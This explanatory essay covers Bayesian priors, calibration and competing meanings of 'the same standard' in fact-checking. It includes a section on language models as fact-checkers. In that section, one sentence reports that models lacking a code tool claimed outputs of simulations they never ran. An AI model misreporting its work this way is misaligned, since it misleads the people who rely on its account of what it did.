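# Even-handed treatment of claims and calibrated priors in AI judgment

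## How a judge combines a prior with evidence

A judge is even-handed if she treats claims alike whichever group or source they concern, and calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the claims turn out true, so that about 80% of the claims she rates at 80% are true. Fact-checkers have long had to be both, and AI systems now do too. The two aims can conflict in ordinary cases. For example, a fact-checker might receive two claims, one from a source with a fair record and one from a source that is usually wrong, and find the same kind of supporting document for each. If she believes both claims equally, she is ignoring what she knows about the sources. If she believes the second claim less, the people behind it can object that the same kind of document counted for less in their case than in someone else's.

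### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that half of the claims from source A are true, and a tenth of those from source B. These shares are base rates. A base rate is the share of cases in a class that have some property. A fact-checker who knows nothing else about a claim can use the base rate for its source as her prior, the probability she gives the claim before she weighs the evidence at hand.

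Suppose next that a document like the one the fact-checker has turns up for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, whichever source made them. (This assumption would be wrong for B if B forged documents.) The evidence is then nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 9. The fact-checker wants to find the posterior, which is the probability of the claim after she has weighed the evidence.

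Bayes' theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, connects these quantities. Write T for "the claim is true", F for "the claim is false" and E for the evidence, and read the upright bar as "given". Then

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

and the same holds with F in place of T. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is often the hardest term to estimate:

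P(T | E) / P(F | E) = [P(T) / P(F)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | F)]

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the line above amounts to this:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

A's claim starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9, or 90%. B's claim starts at 10%, which is odds of 1/9, and multiplying by 9 gives odds of 1, or 50%. Counting claims gives the same answers. Of 1,000 claims from A, 500 are true and 450 of those have a document, while 50 of the 500 false ones have a document too. So 450 of the 500 claims with a document are true, or 90%. Of 1,000 claims from B, 100 are true and 90 of those have a document, while 90 of the 900 false ones have a document too. So 90 of the 180 claims with a document are true, or 50%.

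Good evidence for something improbable can still leave it improbable, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so a randomly chosen one had a 0.87% chance of dying. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with under 6% of those who survived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. Learning that the person was 75 or older therefore raises the probability of death, but only to 8.2%.

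The entry distinguishes two meanings of "evidence" that are often confused. Incremental evidence is what a new item adds, and total evidence is everything that bears on the claim, including the prior. The document multiplies the odds of both claims by 9, but their totals differ because their priors differ. Base rate neglect, the habit of ignoring a relevant base rate, often comes from mistaking the increment for the total. A judge who makes this mistake takes the factor of 9 to mean that the claim is 90% likely, regardless of who made it.

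How large an increase looks depends on the scale. A's claim and B's claim both gain 40 percentage points, but the gains are equal only because of the particular probabilities they started from. A claim that started at 90% would gain only about 9 points from the same document. As a ratio of probabilities, B's claim gains far more, becoming five times as probable while A's becomes less than twice as probable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem*, the choice of scale reverses the ranking. Learning that a student has passed an exam multiplies the probabilities of two hypotheses about which courses she took by 1.88 and 1.42, but multiplies their odds by 2.16 and 106.2. One advantage of odds for even-handed judgment is that the weight of the evidence does not depend on the prior. Two people who disagree about B's honesty can agree that the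 document multiplies the odds of B's claim by 9, and then they disagree only about the prior.

A claim with a low prior can still become probable as evidence accumulates. The posterior after one item of evidence serves as the prior for the next, so a second document of the same kind would raise B's claim from 50% to 90%, the same probability A's claim had after one document. The second document has to be independent of the first, so two copies of one press release don't qualify. Independence here means that, once we know whether the claim is true, finding one document makes finding the other no more or less likely.

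### From a probability to a verdict

Fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts, so they need an acceptance threshold, the posterior above which they accept or assert a claim. The threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that accepting a false claim does harm *f* and rejecting a true one does harm *t*. Accepting a claim with posterior *p* then has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *f*, and rejecting it has an expected harm of *p* × *t*. Accepting has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *f* / (*f* + *t*). If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, the threshold is 80%.

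If the fact-checker's threshold for accepting a claim is 80%, she accepts A's documented claim and rejects B's. Given their base rates, a claim from A needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach the threshold, and a claim from B needs 36. People will disagree about whether this is a single standard or a double one. Her error rates also differ between A and B. She rejects the tenth of A's true claims that have no document, and all of B's true claims, documented or not. She accepts a tenth of A's false claims and none of B's. Theorems about algorithmic fairness link such gaps to unequal base rates.

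B's publicist could fairly say that the fact-checker never accepts his true, documented claims. She could reply that half of the documented claims he sends her are false. Both statements are correct, but neither determines where the threshold should be.

### Calibration

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid explained calibration using the example of events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance. In the long run, 30% of them should happen. The same check works on the fact-checker if she judges 1,000 claims from each source, using both the source and the document. A missing document is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 10% / 90%, or 1/9, which lowers the probability of A's claims to 10% and B's to about 1%.

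| Her forecast | Claims that get it | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A, document found | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 50% | B, document found | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% | A, no document | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 1.2% | B, no document | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |

The first column matches the last, so she is calibrated. This is because her base rates were right, which Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, meaning someone whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, expects to be well calibrated, and he thought the theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. That expectation can be wrong. A fact-checker who wrongly believes that half of B's claims are true can apply Bayes' rule correctly and give a claim a 90% probability when she sees a document, even though only 50% of such claims are true.

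A colleague of this judge refuses on principle to consider who made a claim. He knows only that 600 of the 2,000 claims are true, so his prior is 30% for every claim, and he raises it to 79% when a claim has a document. Across both sources, 680 claims have a document and 540 of those are true, which is 79%, so he is calibrated on the pooled claims. But 90% of A's documented claims are true and only 50% of B's are, so he underrates A's and overrates B's, and the two errors cancel in the total. Only the judge who considers the source has within-group calibration, a stricter property that must hold separately for each group or source.

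*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examines how well language models' confidence tracks their accuracy across eight model families and more than 100 languages, and reports systematic disparities between English and the other languages. A single calibration figure for all users would hide these disparities by averaging over them. Some researchers therefore work on multicalibration, which is calibration across many groups at once, where the groups may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to confidence scores for model answers.

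A judge can be calibrated within each group and still know very little. A third judge, who never opens a document and says 50% for every claim from A and 10% for every claim from B, is perfectly calibrated within each group. A fourth, who says 30% for every claim, is calibrated across the pooled claims but doesn't help anyone decide which ones to believe. Judges therefore need to be assessed on informativeness as well as calibration. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted the lack of an agreed scale of goodness among the main difficulties in checking weather forecasts. His measure, now called the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better.

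| Judge relies on | Forecasts | Calibrated, pooled | Calibrated within source | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall base rate only | 30% | yes | no | 0.210 |
| Source only | 50%, 10% | yes | yes | 0.170 |
| Document only | 79%, 4.5% | yes | no | 0.084 |
| Source and document | 90%, 50%, 10%, 1.2% | yes | yes | 0.072 |

The European weather centre ECMWF splits the score into three parts. Uncertainty reflects how evenly the outcomes divide, and here it is 0.21 for all four judges. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, and in the pooled figures it is zero for all four. Resolution measures how informative the forecasts are, and it accounts for every difference in the last column. The judge who uses only the document scores much better than the judge who uses only the source, because the document carries more information in this example, although of the two only the source judge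 is calibrated within each source. Considering the source as well as the document improves the overall score only a little, but for a documented claim from B it makes the difference between 79% and 50%.

### Language models as judges

Many people now use language models to judge claims. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, and 8% were using them for information about the midterm elections in October 2026, shortly before the vote. Of that 8%, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 71% checked the accuracy of things they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and a third of those users ask them to assess how reliable a news source is,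 according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). On the platform X, users can ask a chatbot to check a post by replying to it. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The users who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. On 188 of the posts, Grok's verdict agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Because fact-checkers disagree this often, the verdicts used as the truth when measuring a model's calibration are also open to dispute.

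Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods is no longer much of an obstacle for AI models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on an invented protein-classification task with eight possible classes. The models were given the prior and the full rules by which each class produces its test results, and their posteriors were compared with the exact ones. Models that had to answer at once did badly. The better ones often identified the most probable class but gave it too much or too little probability. When models could reason before answering, recent ones came close to the exact posterior after any number of test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a harder version, whose likelihoods have no simple formula, until it could run code. Without that tool, models reported the output of simulations they had never run.

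Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related future events, sometimes in one conversation and sometimes in separate ones, and looked for contradictions, such as a higher probability for a narrow event than for a broader one that contains it. Across separate conversations, models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 10%. People who ask about A's claim and people who ask about B's are usually in different conversations, so a difference between the two answers may not reflect any view about the sources.

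In ordinary fact-checking, also, nobody supplies the base rate. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site gave a particular figure and asked again. The 132 sites varied widely in reliability. Here the source's word is the evidence, so its record belongs in the likelihood ratio rather than in the prior, as it did with A and B, but in either place a better record should count for more. In matched pairs, however, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. In nearly half of all trials the model did not change its answer at all, which limited how much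 difference the source could make.

A lack of information about the sources explains only part of this. When asked to rate each site before answering, the models gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with established reliability scores, so they had some information about the sources. But the size of their updates correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings. Newer and larger models were better at telling a helpful claim from a harmful one, but no better at using the source.

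## What "the same standard" can mean

The fact-checker and B's publicist could both call for one standard for everyone and still disagree, because the phrase can mean at least six things. The fact-checker could start from the same prior for both sources, give equal evidence equal weight, use the same acceptance threshold, require the same amount of evidence before accepting a claim, make errors at the same rates, or accept the same share of each source's claims. She could do all six if half of B's claims were true, as half of A's are, and documents were equally informative for both sources. But only a tenth of B's claims are true, so she has to choose among the six.

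### One threshold, unequal burdens

Suppose she accepts a claim once its posterior reaches 90%, which is the right threshold for someone who thinks accepting a false claim is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. A probability of 90% is odds of 9, so

**likelihood ratio needed = 9 / prior odds**

A's claims start at odds of 1 and need a likelihood ratio of 9, which one document supplies. B's claims start at odds of 1/9 and need a likelihood ratio of 81, which takes two independent documents (9 × 9 = 81). At any threshold, B's claims need nine times the likelihood ratio that A's do, because A's prior odds are nine times B's.

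Suppose she now judges 1,000 claims from each source. When a claim from B has one document, she looks for a second, which again exists for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. She accepts the 500 claims from A that have a document, and 450 of them are true. Source B has 180 claims with a first document, and 90 of those also have a second. She accepts these 90, and 81 of them are true.

| Demand | Source A | Source B | Met? |
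|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 50% | 10% | no |
| Equal weight for equal evidence | each document multiplies the odds by 9 | each document multiplies the odds by 9 | yes |
| Same acceptance threshold | 90% | 90% | yes |
| Same amount of evidence | one document | two documents | no |
| Equal error rates | rejects 10% of true claims, accepts 10% of false ones | rejects 19% of true claims, accepts 1% of false ones | no |
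| Equal shares accepted | 50% | 9% | no |

She is calibrated within each group, and 90% of the claims she accepts from each source are true. To meet any of the four demands she fails, she would have to give up either that calibration or her single threshold.

### The six demands in turn

Equal priors conflict directly with calibration. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* (Cao and Banaji, 2016) illustrates the conflict with Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom is a doctor and the other a nurse. Its fairness principle gives each an equal chance of being the doctor, while its base rate principle favors Jonathan because more doctors are men. If A and B shared a prior, whether 10%, 30% or 50%, their documented claims would also share a posterior. But 90% of A's documented claims are true, compared with 50% of B's, so no single posterior is right for both.

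Giving equal weight to equal evidence causes no such trouble. A fact-checker who multiplied B's odds by only 3 for a document would give B's documented claims 25%, although half of them are true, and a calibration check would expose the mistake. But a calibration check won't catch every departure from equal weight. If she opened A's documents and never opened B's, she would give every claim from B a probability of 10%, and she would still be calibrated, because a tenth of them are true. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a similar case, in which a bank tries to keep loans from minority applicants by estimating risk from the applicant's neighborhood and ignoring income and credit history. The bank's estimates are calibrated as long as majority and minority applicants in a neighborhood default at similar rates, but it still turns away creditworthy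 people. A judge therefore has to aim for equal weight as well as calibration.

Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves recommend using the same acceptance threshold. Decision-makers would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then apply one cutoff to everyone. In their example of a judge deciding whom to detain before trial, the cutoff is the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the judge detains anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one. The argument assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever it concerns, and they accept that differences in harm could justify different thresholds. For claims, the harm varies by subject, since a false claim about a drug dose can do more harm than one about a film's budget. It could also vary by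 source, if far more people act on what A says. But B's poor record is not a reason to raise the threshold for B, because the prior already reflects it.

In cases about taking children into care, British courts have had to separate the threshold from the amount of evidence needed to meet it. In *Re H* (1996), summarised in *Evidence allowed*, Lord Nicholls kept a single standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, but held that a more improbable event needs stronger evidence. B's need for a second document follows the same logic. The standard stays the same, though it is easy to think it has risen. In 2008 Baroness Hale, quoted in Family Law (2008), insisted that it was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", however serious the allegation. In the UK Supreme Court case *S-B (Children)* (2009), the trial judge had thought it 60% likely that a baby's father had injured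 him and 40% likely that the mother had, but did not decide which of them was responsible. The Supreme Court found that she had misdirected herself on the standard of proof, and that raising the standard to match the gravity of an allegation was wrong.

If the fact-checker required the same amount of evidence from A and B, she would need a different threshold for each. With one document from either, she would accept A's claims at 90% and B's at 50%, so half of what she accepted from B would be false. With two, 99% of the claims she accepted from A would be true, compared with 90% of those from B. Checking A's claims twice might still be worthwhile, depending on how much checking she can do. She would catch 45 of the 50 false claims she now accepts from A, but she would also lose 45 true ones.

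To equalize the error rates, she would also have to give up the single threshold. She would have to accept B's claims on one document, as she does A's, and she would then reject 10% of the true claims and accept 10% of the false ones from each source. Asking both sources for one document equalizes the error rates here only because B's true claims leave documents as often as A's do. If B were a small organization with poor archives, and only 60% of its true claims left a document, the same rule would reject 10% of A's true claims and 40% of B's.

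A single threshold can produce equal error rates by luck. If the fact-checker had only the first document to go on and set her threshold at 30%, she would accept every documented claim and nothing else. Her error rates would match at that threshold but not at 80%. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) compare three properties of a score: the same distribution in both groups, equal error rates at every threshold, and the same meaning in both groups, of which calibration is a special case. They prove that when base rates differ, a score can have the same distribution and equal error rates only if it carries no information about the outcome. It can have equal error rates and the same meaning only if it predicts perfectly, and no score can have the same distribution and the same meaning. The proof for error rates and calibration comes later.

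Equal shares is the hardest demand to defend when the aim is to sort true claims from false ones. If she accepted half of B's claims, as she does A's, she would accept 500 claims from a source with only 100 true ones, so at least 400 would be false. If she cut A's share to B's 9%, she would reject at least 410 of A's 500 true claims. Even a judge who never made a mistake would fail, because he would accept 500 claims from A and 100 from B. He would pass a test of equal error rates, because his error rate would be zero for both sources. Equal shares makes more sense for something like speaking time in a debate, where the organizers are not trying to decide who is right.

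### A judge who doesn't know the source

The colleague who refuses to consider the source, and so gives every documented claim a 79% chance of being true, meets more of the six demands than the fact-checker. Suppose he sets his threshold at 75% because he considers accepting a false claim three times as bad as rejecting a true one. He then accepts all 680 documented claims, of which 540 are true. He uses the same priors, weights, threshold and evidence requirement for both sources. His error rates are also the same, since he rejects 10% of the true claims and accepts 10% of the false ones from each source. Only the share of claims he accepts differs, at 50% for A and 18% for B.

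Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines probabilities as calibrated for a chosen set of cases when they add up to the number of those cases that turn out true. By that definition, the colleague's 79% is calibrated for all the documented claims together, but not for A's or B's alone.

The colleague's single threshold therefore works as two different ones. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) points out that a common cutoff can apply different effective thresholds to groups when scores are miscalibrated between them. The colleague believes he is accepting claims that are 79% likely to be true, but he accepts B's when they are 50% likely and A's when they are 90% likely.

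Corbett-Davies and Goel give a real case of this kind. COMPAS, an algorithm US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, ignores gender, but women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who applied one cutoff to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women.

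Ignoring the source gives the colleague a Brier score of 0.084, worse than the 0.072 of a judge who knows it. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives a formula in which a calibrated judge's score equals the average of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability given to each claim. The colleague gives 680 claims a *q* of 0.794 and 1,320 claims a *q* of 0.045, which produces his 0.084. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the difference between the two judges' scores refinement loss, the loss from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. About two thirds of it comes from B's 180 documented claims, to which the colleague gives a probability of 79% although only half are true.

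The verdicts differ more than the small gap in scores suggests. If each rejected true claim counts as one unit of harm and each accepted false claim as three, in line with the 75% threshold, the colleague's total harm is 480, because he accepts 140 false claims and rejects 60 true ones. A judge who knows the source, with the same threshold and one document to go on, accepts only A's documented claims. She accepts 50 false claims and rejects 150 true ones, for a total of 300. To reach that lower total, she rejects B's 90 true, documented claims, which the colleague accepts.

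Not knowing a claim's source does less harm to a judge's forecasts of his own results. Höltgen proves that someone whose probabilities are calibrated on every set of cases with equal stakes can correctly predict the total benefit of a policy. If every claim matters equally, the colleague can predict his total harm of 480 exactly, but he can't see that a better policy exists. If more depends on B's claims than on A's, his prediction fails too. Some people would accept these drawbacks for moral reasons, and hiding the source can also protect against a judge whose view of B is wrong.

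### Why people slide between the meanings

When base rates are equal and evidence works the same way for both groups, all six demands agree, so in many ordinary cases nobody needs to say which one they mean. The demands differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone can count how many of B's claims the fact-checker accepted, but calculating her error rates requires establishing which claims were true, and finding her threshold requires knowing what probability she gave each claim. People who suspect the fact-checker of holding B to a higher threshold therefore tend to offer the unequal shares of accepted claims as proof.

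Arguments about political bias in content moderation often take this form. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended dropping the company's fact-checkers in January 2025 by saying that they "have just been too politically biased" (Fortune, 2025). Platforms do penalize conservatives more often. A press release by Mosleh (2024), *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who shared the pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who shared the pro-Biden one.

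Twitter clearly failed the test of equal shares, as its critics say. But the users who shared the Trump hashtag had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, and this held whether professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the sites. A platform that applied one threshold to everyone would therefore suspend more of these users. Mosleh and his co-authors conclude that the unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias, though they allow that their analysis does not rule bias out. These findings don't establish whether Twitter actually used a single threshold.

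Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided relying on fact-checkers by studying Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to posts and a note appears only if users who normally disagree rate it helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that passed, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats, although Democrats posted more. Notes proposed on Republicans' posts also passed more often, at 10.4% against 6.8%. Because raters from both sides had to agree, partisan bias is a less likely explanation than it was for the fact-checkers. But agreement is only a proxy for truth, and these figures do not directly measure how much evidence the raters wanted for each party's posts.

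Changing the method of judging will not end such disputes, because someone can nearly always find a meaning of "the same standard" that the judge fails to meet. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) argues that, outside a few narrow cases, any way of assigning risk scores is open to a reasonable charge of bias, whether people or algorithms assign them.

The argument now extends to AI fact-checkers. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok and Perplexity are both more likely to rate a post on X inaccurate when it comes from a Republican-leaning account. This difference in the share of posts rated inaccurate doesn't show whether either chatbot requires more evidence for one party's claims or applies a different threshold to them.

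## Which base rate belongs in the prior, and how well it is known

So far the fact-checker has given every claim from B a prior of 10%, because a tenth of B's claims are true. But each claim also has a topic, an author and a date, and claims grouped in those ways have their own base rates. She has to choose a group before anyone can say whether her prior is accurate or fair.

### One claim, many classes

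Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose that 100 of B's 1,000 claims are about sport and that 60 of these are true, while only 40 of the other 900 are. B's overall rate is still 10%. If documents turn up at the same rates as before for true and for false claims, regardless of topic, then a documented sports claim from B is 93% likely to be true (54 of 58) and a documented claim about anything else is 30% likely (36 of 122). The fact-checker gives every documented claim from B a 50% chance of being true. She is calibrated on B's documented claims as a whole, just as her colleague who ignored the source was calibrated on the pooled claims. But if her threshold is 80%, she rejects 54 true sports claims that she would accept if she considered the topic, which gives B's publicist a stronger complaint than before.

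A narrower class can fit the claim better, but it contains fewer cases, and a class that matched the claim in every respect would contain only the claim itself. If the fact-checker had checked 100 sports claims from B and found 60 true, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way. A prior between 50% and 70% gives a documented claim a posterior between 90% and 95%, so she would accept the claim anywhere in that range. If she had checked only ten and found six true, the margin would be about 30 points. The posterior could then be anywhere from 79% to 99%, so she could not be sure that it passed her threshold.

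Sometimes there is no narrowest class with any data in it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attend and only 10 pay for. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

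In this version, the totals show that Alfred paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven people unless someone is both, and only ten people paid, so Alfred must have been one of them. If 20 people had paid, the totals would not settle whether he did. Settling it requires information about where the two classes overlap, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that a person without such information should collect it before drawing any conclusion.

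Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, divides the problem into a metaphysical part and an epistemological one. The metaphysical part is what the probability of a claim really is. Hájek thinks it dissolves once we accept that probabilities are always conditional on something. A claim has one probability given that B made it and another given that it is about sport, but it has no unconditional probability. The epistemological part is which of these probabilities should guide someone who has to form a belief, and he concedes that it remains a problem.

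A judge who assesses many claims can test a choice of base rate better than a judge who assesses only one. Suppose one fact-checker gives each of outlet B's sports claims a 10% chance of being true because it comes from B, and another gives each a 70% chance because 70% of sports claims across all outlets are true. If they check 100 of these claims and find that 60 are true, the first estimate was 50 percentage points too low and the second was 10 points too high.

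Roth and Tolbert describe a general procedure of this kind for any two models that make predictions about the same cases:

1. Collect the cases where the two predictions differ by more than some margin.
2. Separate the cases where the first model gives the higher probability from those where the second does, and keep the larger set.
3. Find out how often the predicted outcome happened in that set. The models' average predictions for it differ by more than the margin, so the true share cannot be close to both.
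4. Correct whichever model was wrong, which lowers its Brier score, and start again.

A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the models rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough to bring two fairly good models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

Those cases need known outcomes, however. AI fact-checkers handle far more than 34,000 claims, but few have an answer that everyone accepts. Two models can also agree because both omit the same class, as they would if neither treated B's sports claims separately.

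### Whether the evidence permits more than one prior

Two fact-checkers with the same archive might still choose different priors for B. *The Uniqueness Thesis* (2016) surveys the thesis it is named after, that a body of evidence has only one rational response. If the thesis is true, at least one of the fact-checkers has made a mistake. Permissivists think that several responses can be rational. Bayesians also disagree about whether there is one rational set of probabilities to start from before any evidence comes in, or many.

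Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, defend permissivism. They argue that outside deductive logic, evidence often supports a conclusion only relative to a method of reasoning, and that more than one method is rational. Kopec's reason is that people can rationally have different goals when they form beliefs. Titelbaum's reason is closer to the reference class problem. If evidence alone determined what to believe, some ways of classifying things would have to count for more than others. Nobody could learn from the evidence which ways count for more, because they would already have to know that to tell what the evidence supported. Titelbaum is unwilling to assume that people can know this without evidence.

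Greco and Hedden defend Uniqueness in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* by asking why people call beliefs rational. One reason is to identify people whose opinions are worth adopting. If the fact-checker calls two colleagues' opinions about B rational, and they have all the evidence she has, she should be willing to adopt both. But she cannot give the same claim a prior of both 10% and 50%. Defenders of Uniqueness also doubt that people who seem to disagree rationally have the same evidence. Jurors at the same trial bring different experience to it, and two fact-checkers have probably read different stories from B.

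Greco and Hedden also mention the possibility that the one rational response is sometimes a range of probabilities. A fact-checker who thought the evidence supported anything from 5% to 20% for B's claims would put a documented claim at 32% to 69%. Since that whole range is below 80%, she could reject the claim without settling on a single prior. More evidence would also make the choice of prior less important. After two documents, priors of 10% and 50% lead to posteriors only 9 points apart.

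The disagreement affects what it means to call a prior biased. According to a review of his book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly understands bias as a systematic departure from a norm. If Uniqueness is true, the norm is the one prior that the evidence supports, and a fact-checker who always starts B's claims below it is biased against B, however sincere she is. If permissivism is true, B's publicist can't show bias just by pointing out that she could have chosen a higher prior. He could argue that her prior is lower than any the evidence permits, or that she chooses reference classes inconsistently. For example, she might disregard A's old errors because A has a new editor, but count B's old errors even though B has a new editor too. Kelly connects many biases with failures to treat like cases alike, and this inconsistency would be such a failure on either view.

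A prior can also be wrong through no fault of the judge. The fact-checker's archive might happen to contain mostly B's worst stories. Kelly seems to count beliefs based on misleading evidence as biased, because they systematically miss the truth. His reviewer objects that people who once believed that the sun goes around the earth were following their evidence, and were mistaken but not biased. Kelly allows for a sense of "biased" that carries no blame, as when we call a coin biased, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing such a sense. Whether or not we call the fact-checker with the misleading archive biased, the remedy is a better archive, which a fact-checker who chooses classes inconsistently would still misuse.

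### When a specific fact makes the group irrelevant

The choice between reference classes is sometimes easy because one fact makes another irrelevant. Roth and Tolbert give an example from the life of the historian John Hope Franklin, one of the few Black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, so if she had known only his race, she might have had some statistical reason to think he worked there. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and she could see that he did not, so his race gave her no further evidence about whether he was an attendant.

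Statisticians say that the uniform screens off race. In general, a specific fact S screens off group membership G from an outcome T when

P(T | S, G) = P(T | S)

so that anyone who knows S can ignore G and lose no accuracy.

In 2017 Cao, Banaji and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether people notice when this happens. In their main scenario, a charity invites medical professionals to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses. It is likely to invite a doctor and unlikely to invite a nurse. More men than women are doctors, so if we know only their gender, the charity is more likely to invite a man than a woman.

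Suppose that 80% of the men and 30% of the women are doctors, the rest are nurses, and the charity invites 90% of doctors and 10% of nurses. A man then has a 74% chance of being invited and a woman 34%. But a female doctor has a 90% chance, the same as a male doctor. Someone who knows she is a doctor and still gives her a lower chance is both inaccurate and unfair. The conflict between base rates and equal treatment, which Cao and Banaji illustrated earlier with Jonathan and Elizabeth, disappears once we know each person's profession.

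The researchers recruited the experiments' 5,138 participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read a scenario and rated how likely two outcomes were, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). In the first experiment, some rated a male and a female nurse, and others a male and a female doctor. The two ratings should have been the same, but they differed by almost two points. Most of the difference disappeared in a later experiment with three changes to the scenario.

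| Average rating of the chance of an invitation | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, original scenario | 3.70 | 5.58 |
| Doctor, original scenario | 6.18 | 4.36 |
| Nurse, after the three changes | 4.46 | 4.61 |
| Doctor, after the three changes | 5.76 | 5.51 |

The researchers called this error base rate intrusion and treated it as the opposite of base rate neglect. They found it again in scenarios about race, nationality and age.

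In the original ratings, participants thought a female nurse was more likely to get an invitation than a female doctor, even though the charity preferred doctors. If they had simply remembered that the charity invites more men, they would have favored the man in both professions.

Participants did make that simpler mistake in a parallel scenario about spoons. A factory keeps intact spoons and discards broken ones, and plastic spoons break more often. Participants thought the factory more likely to keep a metal spoon than a plastic one, whether both were intact or both were broken. With doctors and nurses, they seem instead to have rated how well each person's gender fitted the job. The effect persisted when the researchers added a comprehension check, so careless reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but some participants may still have answered a different question from the one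 asked.

The three changes addressed this and two other possible causes. The researchers removed the statement that the charity would invite more men than women, in case participants confused how things were with how they ought to be. They removed references to the jobs that men and women usually do, because people tend to assume that whatever they read is relevant. They also identified each person individually, to make clear which facts were known and what remained to be judged. Making only one or two of the changes was not enough. With all three, the remaining gap was 0.15 points for nurses and 0.25 for doctors. Only the gap for doctors was statistically significant, but the mistake about spoons also remained.

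A fact-checker cannot use this remedy in full. Removing the base rates works when they are irrelevant to every judgment, but she has to ignore B's record only for the claims she can settle and still needs it for the rest. In the running example, the source still matters once she has the document, since 90% of A's documented claims are true and only 50% of B's are. Better evidence might make the source irrelevant. If B reports that a company lost money last year, for example, reliable audited accounts would settle the claim regardless of B's record.

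Knowing where a claim came from can have a similar effect. If A and B reprint the same news agency story, she should go by the agency's record, unless B tends to pick the agency's least accurate stories. She can test for this by checking whether the share of true stories still differs between A and B when she counts only the reprints.

### Base rates by political side

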